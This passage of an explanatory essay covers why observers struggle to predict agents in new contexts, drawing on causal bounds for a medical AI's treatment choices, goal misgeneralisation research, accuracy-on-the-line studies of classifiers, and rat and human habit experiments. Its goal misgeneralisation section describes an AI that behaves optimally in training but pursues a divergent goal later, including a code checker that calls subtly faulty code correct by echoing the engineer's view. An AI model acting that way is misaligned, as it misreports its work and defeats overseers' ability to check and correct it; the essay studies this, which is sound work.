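Theorem 2 covers an agent that is grounded in several environments. Suppose all the new patients will have blood pressure 1 and follow a special diet. In one hospital where the AI has worked, 40% of patients meet both conditions. In another, all patients follow the diet and 80% have blood pressure 1. If treatment 1 cures all patients who meet both conditions and treatment 0 cures half of them, the first hospital's data give a lowest gap of −0.4, as before. The second hospital's data give 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

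In general, the observer can take the tightest lower limit for one action and the tightest upper limit for the other, even if they come from different environments. Adding environments of this kind never loosens the limits, so an observer has a reason to choose them deliberately. Bellot and colleagues state that the theorem is exact for any number of environments, but their written proof constructs the matching worst case only for two.

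Theorem 3 concerns an agent that knows something will change but not how. For example, the medical AI might be told only that the causes of blood pressure are different in its next hospital. The preference gap can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the data. This is because the AI might expect every patient's blood pressure to be the opposite of what it would have been. No observation shows how a patient would respond at the opposite level, so in a model that fits all the data, treatment 1 could then cure everyone and treatment 0 no one, or the reverse.

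Observers often know a little more than this. Suppose the next hospital has older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure 1, and both the observer and the AI know this figure but not the reason for it. For a patient at that level, the lowest gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least

1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56

The same calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives −1, which is no better than having no data. If the figure were 100%, the limits would be −0.4 and −0.8 again. Unlike Theorem 1, this test is not exact, so an agent may be predictable even if it fails.

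### Weaker assumptions

Real agents rarely meet the assumptions fully, and relaxing them generally widens the limits. If the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong, the observer has to consider every set of probabilities close to the true ones. Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Their limits moved from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They found these figures by random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Lowering each observed share by as much as the error allows gives limits of −0.6 and −0.9.

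An agent may also fail to notice small differences between actions. If it reliably rejects an action only when another is better by more than some margin λ, the proof requires the lowest gap to exceed λ instead of zero. With a margin of 0.1, the proof would no longer work for the hospital where 70% of patients had blood pressure 1, because the guaranteed gap was only 0.05. More than about 73% of patients would need to have blood pressure 1 for the proof to work.

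Extra knowledge about causes, by contrast, narrows the limits. If the AI believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect patients with artificially fixed blood pressure to respond like those who had it naturally. It would then value treatment 1 at 1 and treatment 0 at 0.5, so it would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, in which this holds only within groups defined by some third variable, still narrows the limits. The observer has to know that the AI also makes this assumption, because the AI acts on its own model.

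The most serious difficulty is that the record may not show the agent's real utility. Training may have given the medical AI its own idea of a healthy patient, which usually agrees with the medical test in the record. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the preference gap can again be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Suppose the observer can assume that when a patient is healthy by the medical test, the AI also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least α. The gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least 0.4α − 1, and the gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2α − 1. With α = 0.9, these lower bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.

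Limits of this form are never above zero, however strong the agreement and whatever the data, so this assumption alone never rules out an action. It restricts how the AI judges healthy patients but not sick ones, so an AI that counted everybody as healthy would satisfy it perfectly and have no reason to prefer either treatment. The observer also needs a limit on how often the AI counts sick patients as healthy. If the AI does this at most 10% of the time, and α is 0.9, proofs become possible again. In the simple version of the medical example, a proof would then need more than 74% of the patients to have had blood pressure 1 naturally, instead of 67%.

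Nobody observes the AI's real utility, so the record can't supply these percentages. One argument for a high α is that an AI whose goal often conflicted with the measured one would have done badly in training. This is plausible, but it applies only to conflicts that came up in training often enough to affect the score.

The results also do not cover feedback loops between variables or errors from small samples. They treat every model that fits the data as possible, however far-fetched. An observer with reason to think model B much less likely than model A could forecast treatment 1 with some confidence, even without a proof.

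### What competence reveals about beliefs

The theorems so far assume that the agent has an accurate model of the observed environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) started instead from the agent's competence. In *General agents need world models*, they proved that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. Bellot and colleagues summarise the competence condition as a limit on *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result, across a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks.

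Bets roughly illustrate how choices can reveal a model. Suppose a robot pursues whatever goal a person gives it, and the person asks it to get either a coffee from one press of the drinks machine or a red ball from one draw from a bag. If the robot goes to the bag when 60% of the balls are red but to the machine when only 50% are, it must put the chance of coffee between 50% and 60%. Repeating the request with other percentages would narrow the range, and the person could run similar tests on everything else the robot can do.

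An observer can use the extracted model to work out what the agent would do in that environment given any goal, but the model does not include the agent's actual goal. A courier robot that wants to deliver parcels and one that wants to lose them may have identical beliefs about where each road leads. In the example with the bets, the person supplied the goals, and the robot's skill at pursuing them does not show what it would pursue without instructions, or whether it would follow instructions in a new context.

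The extracted model may not show what the agent believes about a new context either. Models A and B make the same predictions about every treatment in the original hospital, so a predictive model of that hospital would be the same for both unless the AI can change blood pressure itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that goes further. In almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that adapts nearly perfectly to every change must have a nearly correct causal model, so it could not hold whichever of A and B was false. But to use this theorem, the observer would already have to know that the agent would do well in contexts where nobody has watched it.

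Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even when it is fully grounded. Suppose 70% of the people in one group do well after a decision. To judge whether the decision is fair, one might ask how many of the same people would have done well if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that the agent's answer could be anything from none to all of them. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the agent considers its decision unfair, or nearly fair, in this sense.

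They argue that behaviour does limit an agent's beliefs about harm, meaning how often a patient would have done better with a different treatment. Their formula cannot be right in general, because it assigns the maximum harm when both treatments always work, but their conclusion still holds when the formula is corrected. If treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, then between 0% and 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1.

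### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl and colleagues study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check. One of their results applies to training for any purpose. It concerns a training environment that is *ambiguous* between two goals, meaning that exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training context. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other context, every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first.

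*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent is optimal for the intended goal in training but, in a new context, competently pursues a different goal and does very badly at the intended one. An agent that became confused in the new context would not count.

The impossibility lemma concerns a training method that might produce any agent whose policies are optimal in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues the divergent goal optimally in every context and has a correct model of the world. Because the training environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so the method might produce it. But it does very badly by the intended goal in the context where the two goals diverge.

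This agent has a correct model of the world, so extracting its model would not distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal. A good enough account of an agent's beliefs therefore need not reveal its goal, though the work of Richens and colleagues might naturally lead one to hope that it would.

The lemma proves that such a divergence is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is. It depends mainly on the assumption that training might produce any of the optimal agents. The result would not apply to a training method whose inductive bias ruled out the divergent goal, even if the training data were just as ambiguous. An observer can't tell which goal an agent has from its perfect training performance alone, but may have good grounds for a prediction if they also understand the method's bias.

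For example, suppose developers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI might learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. Both goals lead to the same answers until the AI sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI with the first goal then reports the fault, while one with the second calls the code correct.

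If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to anticipate, the two goals require different answers in training too. Friedl and colleagues prove that any agent that is optimal for the training reward must then predict the engineer's opinion instead of giving its own. The mistakes make the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but it is not the behaviour its developers would want.

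Friedl and colleagues note that the limits for agents with hidden utilities cover only goals that remain statistically related to the measured one. In the coding example, the engineer's opinion and the truth agree in every training case. But if none of the training code contained subtle faults, the share p of observed cases with the new condition is zero, and this perfect agreement does not let an observer rule out either answer.

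## Why does prediction fail suddenly instead of gradually?

An observer could predict the code-checking AI's verdicts correctly for years, then be wrong about the first fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how large the drop in accuracy should be. The derivation below is original.

### From certainty to a guess

Suppose several strategies fit an agent's record equally well, and each always produces the same action when a situation recurs. In familiar situations they all produce the same action, so a correct forecast is no evidence for one strategy over another. If an observer gives two strategies probabilities of 70% and 30%, a thousand correct forecasts in familiar situations leave those probabilities unchanged.

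In a separating situation, the observer's best forecast is the most probable action. Call that action's probability m. If the observer's probabilities match how common the strategies are among agents of this kind, m is also the share of these forecasts that will be correct. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger are equally likely. Two of the three defect in round 12, so m is 2/3. If the player defects, only tit for tat and grim trigger remain, and m for round 13 is 1/2. One defection by the partner has therefore reduced the observer's accuracy from 100% to 67%, and then to 50%.

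If a fraction s of the situations in a new context are separating ones, average accuracy is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × m = 1 − s(1 − m)

Over n independent steps, the chance of meeting at least one separating situation is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Share of separating situations (s) | Average accuracy if m = 0.5 | Average accuracy if m = 0.9 | Chance of at least one in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
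| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

Average accuracy falls in a straight line as s rises, so prediction fails suddenly when s jumps. A small change in the world can cause such a jump. For example, a single defection can take the players into histories that nobody has seen.

Average accuracy can also look reassuring when the risk is not small. With s = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the observer is right 99.5% of the time. But 63% of runs of 100 steps include a separating situation, and the observer gets the first one wrong in half of those, or about 32% of all runs. If a single mistake is enough to cause harm, the 32% matters more than the 99.5%. The share of runs with a mistake may be higher if one mistake leads to more unfamiliar situations, as can happen when a system imitates someone else's actions.

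A long run of successful predictions shows that separating situations were rare in the old context. If they had made up 0.3% of it, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing none in a thousand situations. But this doesn't help once the context changes and separating situations become common.

### Cutoffs and shared assumptions

An agent that always picks the best option does so however small its advantage, so a tiny change in the options' values can completely change what the agent does. The tea drinker at the drinks machine values tea at 10, coffee at −2 and walking past at 3. If the operator slowly raises the chance of coffee from 50%, the tea drinker still buys every day at 58%, when a purchase is worth 3.04 on average, but stops buying at 59%, when it is worth 2.92. An observer who mistook this customer for a coffee drinker would keep predicting a purchase, and that one-point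 increase would make the prediction wrong on every visit instead of right.

A fixed cutoff caused a similar collapse in a system for detecting fake news. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports tests of DistilBERT, a small language model, using the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a system catches nearly all its targets with few false alarms. The model scored 0.9999 on validation articles, but on topics absent from training its score averaged 0.26 over five random seeds. Its internal ratings still ranked a random real article and a random fake one in the right order about 95% of the time. With the best possible cutoff for the new topics, the model would have scored 0.80. Most of the loss therefore came from applying the old cutoff to ratings that had shifted, but finding the better cutoff would have required labelled articles on the new topics.

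Mistakes also come in groups when many forecasts depend on one assumption. Suppose an observer makes ten forecasts, each with a 50% chance of being right. If the forecasts are independent, the observer will get between two and eight right about 98% of the time. If all ten follow from a single assumption about the agent's strategy, the observer will get either all ten right or all ten wrong. Average accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the shared assumption raises the chance of getting all ten wrong from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2.

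### An offer that gets nothing

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, built a small model in which a player loses everything because of a wrong assumption about a strategy. It uses the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about the money on offer would accept any positive amount, but in experiments people often refuse low offers. They may dislike unfair treatment in itself, or want a reputation that will bring better offers later.

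In the model, the responder accepts any offer of at least 0.4 of the pot and considers lower offers unfair. Accepting an unfair offer x is worth x − F, where F measures the responder's dislike of unfairness. Refusing it is worth I, the future gain the responder expects from refusing. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if x is greater than F + I.

Suppose a fairness-minded responder has F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and a reputation-minded one has F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. F + I is 0.2 for both, so both accept offers above 0.2 and refuse offers below it. Repeated play can't show the proposer which one it is facing, so the proposer's probabilities for the two never change.

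The proposer and responder then play a game that both know is a one-off. Refusing an offer can no longer bring future gain, so the term *I* drops out. A fairness-minded responder now accepts any offer above 0.15, and a reputation-minded one accepts any offer above 0.05. The proposer's two sensible offers are therefore just above 0.05 and just above 0.15.

| Offer | Fairness-minded responder | Reputation-minded responder | Proposer's expected share if the two are equally likely | Proposer's expected share if fairness-minded has only 10% |
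|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.05 | refuses | accepts | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| About 0.15 | accepts | accepts | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A proposer who thinks the two types of responder are equally likely offers about 0.15, which both types accept, and keeps 0.85. A proposer who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the responder is fairness-minded offers about 0.05, because a 90% chance of keeping 0.95 gives an expected payoff of 0.855, which is 0.005 more. If the responder is fairness-minded, that proposer gets nothing. The proposer switches to the lower offer when the probability of the reputation-minded type reaches 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5%. Near that point, a tiny difference in the proposer's starting beliefs can decide whether the proposer keeps 85% of the pot or loses all of it.

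This proposer would forecast responses to random offers quite well. The two responders differ only on offers between 0.05 and 0.15, so if offers were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a proposer who mistook a fairness-minded responder for a reputation-minded one would still be right 90% of the time. But the proposer looks for the lowest offer the responder will accept, and under the wrong assumption that offer falls between 0.05 and 0.15, where the forecast fails. Anyone who uses a prediction to get the best deal can be led in this way to a situation where the assumed agent and the real one behave differently.

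Clifton gives two reasons to expect the problem to be worse when agents deal with each other. First, the observer has more to model, and may have to consider what the responder thinks proposers will do and what the responder thinks proposers think. Second, agents can have a reason to hide their differences. A responder who would accept a poor offer in private may refuse it in public to look like someone who never would. Clifton suggests starting with well-chosen probabilities and averaging over many possible models. But the proposer who gave 10% to the fairness-minded type averaged over both models and still made the losing offer, so averaging offers little protection when the starting probabilities are bad.

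### When accuracy declines slowly

Predictions fail more gradually when agents choose partly at random. Suppose the tea drinker makes mistakes as described earlier, serious ones less often than minor ones. The tea drinker then buys on 73% of visits when the chance of coffee is 50%, on 51% when it is 58%, on 48% when it is 59%, and on 2% when it is 90%. An observer who always forecasts a purchase loses about 3 percentage points of accuracy between 58% and 59%, rather than the 100 points lost when the tea drinker makes no mistakes. But the same randomness makes the observer wrong on more than a quarter of visits even in the old context.

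Some actions are amounts, and forecasts of these can be slightly wrong. A diner who always tips 10% and one who always tips £3 leave the same tip on a £30 bill. Their tips differ by 30p on a £33 bill and by £3 on a £60 bill. If an observer mistakes one diner for the other, the error in the forecast grows steadily as the bill moves away from £30.

The average accuracy of a forecast can also decline steadily when each player changes suddenly, because different players may change at different points. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, there might be ten equally likely kinds of player, the first of which stops cooperating after its partner defects once, the second after two defections, and so on up to ten. A forecast of continued cooperation would be right for 90% of players after one defection, 80% after two, and none after ten.

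Finally, the context may change gradually. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing text classifiers under *provenance shift*, a change in how often each source of data goes with each answer. One example is a system that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. Suppose the system has learned only to recognise where a note came from. It answers yes for site 1, where 90% of notes mention substance abuse, and no for site 2, where 10% do. With equal numbers of notes from each site, it is right 90% of the time. If the rate at site 1 drops to 50%, the system's accuracy falls to 70%, and if the rate drops to 10%, accuracy falls to 50%. The system uses the same bad strategy throughout, but its accuracy declines only as fast as the notes change.

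### Accuracy on the line

If equivalent strategies often diverged sharply, systems that did equally well in training should do very differently in a new context. Image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, are a good test because researchers can train thousands of them on the same pictures. A classifier's accuracy is how often it gives the correct label, so it is also the accuracy of an observer who always predicts that the classifier will be right.

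In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For many changes of context, the results fell almost exactly on a line. The line had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small pictures in ten categories, and on a second collection that other researchers had made by closely following the original method. For satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018, the R² was 0.984. Old methods and modern neural networks fell on the same lines. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, changed its position on the line but kept it on that line.

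The line appears when both accuracies are on the *probit* scale, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about ten times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. For CIFAR-10.1, another remake of CIFAR-10, a later study by Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, gives the line as

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.216

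A model with 95% accuracy on the old pictures should have about 88% on the new ones, and a model with 90% should have about 81%. The loss is noticeable but moderate, and anyone who knows the line relating old accuracy to new accuracy can predict it.

Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception in a collection of breast tissue images, where models had to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a model that relies on these details may get many of the new samples wrong at once. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-10, making the test pictures more similar to each other made accuracy on unfamiliar data vary more, as one would expect if a model that gets one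 picture wrong tends to get similar ones wrong too.

To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues used a simple mathematical model in which each example is a list of d numbers from one of two overlapping clusters, and a classifier divides the clusters with a flat boundary. A change of context multiplies the distance between the centres of the clusters by α and the noise by γ, and also shifts the two centres by β in opposite directions along a randomly chosen line. If σ is the original noise, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

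|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

For example, suppose α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy should then drop to about 87.5%. If each example has 100,000 numbers, the new accuracy will be within 0.1 percentage points of that figure with 95% probability. With only ten numbers per example, it is guaranteed with the same probability only to fall between about 76% and 94%. When there are many dimensions, a random shift hardly affects the particular direction that a classifier relies on.

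The result depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifiers. If someone who knows how the classifiers work chooses the direction of the shift, models with the same accuracy on the old data can have very different accuracies on the new data. A separating situation resembles such a deliberately chosen shift because it changes what one strategy relies on and another ignores. The result also depends on the pattern of the noise. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise that varied in the same way as the pictures gave 0.93.

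### Agreement on the line

Finding the line for accuracy requires correct labels in the new context, which may be expensive. Baek and colleagues avoided this by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, so did the rate of agreement, and the two lines were nearly the same.

| Change of context | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
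|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Fog added to CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In the first three cases, researchers can use the line for agreement to estimate accuracy. Where such lines held, the estimates were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. In the last two cases, the poor fit for agreement is a sign that accuracy may be unpredictable. The matching slopes seem to occur only in neural networks, and nobody has fully explained them.

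Agreement between two models also gives s, the share of situations that separate them, because those are the situations where they disagree. According to the line for CIFAR-10.1, two networks that agree on 95% of the old pictures will agree on about 89% of the new ones. So s rises from 5% to about 11%, which makes prediction worse but does not make it collapse suddenly.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later extended the method to large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task. The lines for accuracy and agreement matched only when the adapted models differed from each other in suitable ways. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting performance, found that agreement still ranked results well on two unfamiliar image collections, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98.

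### Where the lines break

The lines may be common partly because of which changes researchers have chosen to test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) studied tests meant to reveal whether a model relies on spurious cues, which go with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. They worked out which changes of context would reveal this, and showed that under those changes there should be no strong positive line between accuracy in the old context and accuracy in the new one. Most of the popular tests do produce such a line, so they probably leave the misleading cues largely intact. A model could do well on these tests and still fail sharply when a cue reverses.

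An average over a large test can also hide opposite trends. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to judge whether chest X-rays showed any medical finding, then tested them on images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Across the whole test, models that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a selected group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. A large minority of images can outweigh the rest. If one model is 20 percentage points more accurate than another on 23% of images and 3 points less accurate on the other 77%, its overall accuracy is still about 2 points higher.

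The researchers had searched for the group of images that would make the correlation as negative as possible, so some of the negative correlation could be due to chance. To guard against this, they selected images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The result held even when the two sets used different architectures, and randomly chosen groups of images kept the positive trend. The negative group ranged from about 75% of the X-rays to 6% of a collection of drawings. A negative correlation means that the models with the best records tended to do worse on those images, which can happen without any model collapsing.

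Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) showed that spurious cues can also make the relationship between the two accuracies nonlinear. Agreement is then higher than accuracy, so an observer who used it to estimate accuracy would be too optimistic.

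A language model's performance in one new context may be a poor guide to its performance in another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo2 and OPT models through further training and tested them on several unfamiliar datasets. After allowing for performance on familiar data, they found that doing better on one unfamiliar dataset could go with doing better or worse on another, depending on the model.

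### Average accuracy and individual actions

Even when a line holds perfectly, it predicts how many answers a model will get right but not which ones. Suppose an observer correctly expects two classifiers to be 80% accurate on 1,000 new pictures. The classifiers might make the same 200 mistakes, or they might have no mistakes in common and disagree about 400 pictures. In either case, an observer who always forecast the correct label would be right 800 times for each classifier. To do better, the observer would need to know which pictures each classifier is likely to get wrong, and therefore something about its strategy.

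The average can change smoothly because it combines many abrupt changes that happen at different points. As fog thickens, a classifier fails to recognise one picture, then another, so the number it recognises falls gradually, like the cooperation of the ten kinds of player with different limits. But if one feature of the new context affects all the pictures, as a different stain might affect every tissue sample, the average can drop as suddenly as a single answer changes.

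High averages can also hide inconsistency on individual problems. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine language models on mathematical statements, each worded in several ways. In 22% of model-theorem pairs, the model failed on roughly half of the paraphrases. Models with higher overall accuracy were also more consistent, but the average could not show which theorems a model would handle inconsistently.

An average over several models can fail to describe any of them. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examined twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut that worked only in familiar situations. All twelve got a perfect score on a standard check of whether their internal numbers contained the information needed for the task. In the new context, six models had an accuracy of 100% and the other six had 14%. The average was 57%, so predicting 57% for any one model would have been wrong by more than 40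 percentage points.

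## Do people and animals that behave alike come apart in new contexts?

Animals and people that have behaved identically often act differently from one another once an experimenter changes the situation. Psychologists have designed experiments to show this since the 1940s, when they disagreed about what a rat learns by finding food in a maze. Clark Hull thought that rats acquire habits, which link a stimulus, such as a junction, to a response, such as a right turn. Edward Tolman thought that a rat learns the layout of its surroundings and goes where it expects the food to be.

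### A place or a turn

The *plus-maze* has four arms in the shape of a cross. Suppose a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It could learn either to go to the west arm or to turn right at the junction. Both strategies lead to the food every time, so more of these trials won't show which one the rat uses. A *probe trial* that starts in the south arm distinguishes them. A rat that has learned the place turns left, while a rat that has learned the turn goes right and ends up in the east arm.

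In *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) gave rats probe trials on days 8 and 16 of training. Most of the untreated rats went to the place where they had found food on day 8, but most repeated the turn they had made in training on day 16. The rats had run the same route to the same food on every training day in between, so their ordinary behaviour gave no sign of the change. Anyone who used the first probe trial to predict the second would have been wrong about most of them.

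*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* also tested which parts of the brain each strategy depended on. Just before the probe trial, some rats received an injection of lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly switches off a small region of the brain. On day 8, rats with an inactive hippocampus showed no preference for either arm, while inactivating the caudate nucleus made no difference. On day 16, inactivating the hippocampus made no difference, but rats with an inactive caudate nucleus went to the place.

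These last rats still knew where the food was, although without the injection most of them would have made the turn. A rat can learn both strategies, so the question of which one it has learned may have no single answer. An observer needs to know which strategy will control the rat's next choice.

A probe trial has only two outcomes, so a rat that guesses will look like a place learner half the time. If 16 out of 20 rats go to the west arm, perhaps 16 know the place and 4 know the turn, or perhaps 12 know the place and 8 are guessing. A rat that had learned to head west, without knowing any specific spot, would also look like a place learner. The experimenter would have to move the whole maze across the room to distinguish heading west from knowing the place.

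Goodman's (2021) review, *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a similar problem with an earlier version of the test. Blodgett and McCutchan put a single reflective disc outside the maze and moved it to the opposite side for the probe trial. Most of their rats ignored the disc and made the usual turn. But even a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run towards a shiny object, a habit of the kind Hull described. Later experimenters put several objects around the room and moved the rat's starting point instead.

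Other laboratories found that either strategy could dominate, depending on the conditions. Goodman reports that rats tend to learn places faster when there is plenty to see around the maze, and turns faster when there is little. Trials 30 seconds apart favour learning places, while trials 15 to 30 minutes apart favour learning turns. Stress also favours turns. In mazes filled with water, some rats start with the turn and shift to the place later, perhaps because swimming is stressful at first. By 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that it would be "fruitless" to go on asking which strategy was natural to rats. But an observer who cannot tell a rat's strategy from its choices can get some indication of it from the room and the training schedule.

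When the starting point changes, the forecast for a single rat is either right or wrong. Accuracy across a group depends on the proportion of rats using each strategy, which can shift gradually as training goes on.

### A goal or a habit

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing produces it, which psychologists call *goal-directed* behaviour. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing by *habit*, whether or not the rat still wants the food. The rat can press at the same rate in both cases.

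Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) distinguished goal-directed actions from habits with a method called *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets. A goal-directed rat should now press less, while a rat pressing out of habit should carry on. Withholding the pellets is essential, because a rat that received a disgusting pellet after each press would soon learn to stop, even if it had started out of habit.

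The rats pressed less, so their behaviour was at least partly goal-directed. Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, rats still responded to devaluation. After 500, they pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still attractive. This *overtraining effect* resembles the shift from places to turns in the maze.

The reward schedule matters as well. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that rats trained on a *ratio* schedule were more sensitive to devaluation than rats trained on an *interval* schedule. On a ratio schedule, a reward depends on the number of presses. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. One explanation for the finding is that a rat on an interval schedule has little chance to notice that its pressing affects how much food it gets. If a ratio schedule rewards one press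 in ten on average, a rat that speeds up from 60 presses a minute to 120 doubles its rewards from 6 to 12 a minute. If an interval schedule makes a reward available after 10 seconds on average, the same increase in pressing raises the rat's rewards only from about 5.7 to 5.9 a minute.

Later experiments with rats have not always followed this pattern:

- On a ratio schedule for alcohol, rats remained sensitive to devaluation after 50 sessions and after at least 100, according to *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*. Individual rats varied, with some becoming more sensitive over time and others less.
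- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever appeared at the start of each trial. Rats were sensitive after one session but had become insensitive by the sixth, which is much faster than usual.
- *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the opposite order. Rats were sensitive after 16 sessions, but not after 2 or 8.
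- When rats had to perform a sequence of actions, ten days of twice-daily sessions did not make the sequence habitual, as *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* describes.

So the amount of training alone does not reliably predict whether a rat will stop pressing. An observer would also need to know the schedule, the task and what signals the start of a trial, and individual rats would still differ.

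### Overtraining in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported an overtraining effect in people. Their 31 participants pressed buttons for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days largely kept pressing.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments designed to produce the same effect. In the first two, participants pressed a pedal to avoid a mild shock or an unpleasant noise, and the experimenter then disconnected one electrode or removed one earphone. In the third, participants earned pictures of coins, some of which then lost their value. The last two closely copied the original snack experiment, but without the scanner.

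| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

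None of the five experiments showed that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference as if it did. The evidence from the other two was weaker. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials adjusted somewhat less than people with 4, but people with 96 trials did not, which is hard to explain if habits strengthen with training.

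The graded averages may hide sharper differences between people. In the shock experiment, responses to the harmless signal fell by 74% on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If 74% of participants had stopped completely and the rest had not changed at all, the standard deviation would have been about 44 points, so many participants probably either stopped or carried on as before. But with only three test trials per signal, partial reductions were hard to detect. In the noise experiment, which had eight test trials per signal, the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 41 for an all-or-nothing split. More of those participants must have reduced their responses only partly.

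In the New York snack experiment, people with one day of training pressed only 0.24 times a second less for a snack they no longer wanted. That was a drop of less than a tenth, since they had pressed roughly three times a second during training. An observer who assumed that people press only for what they want would have been very wrong about both groups.

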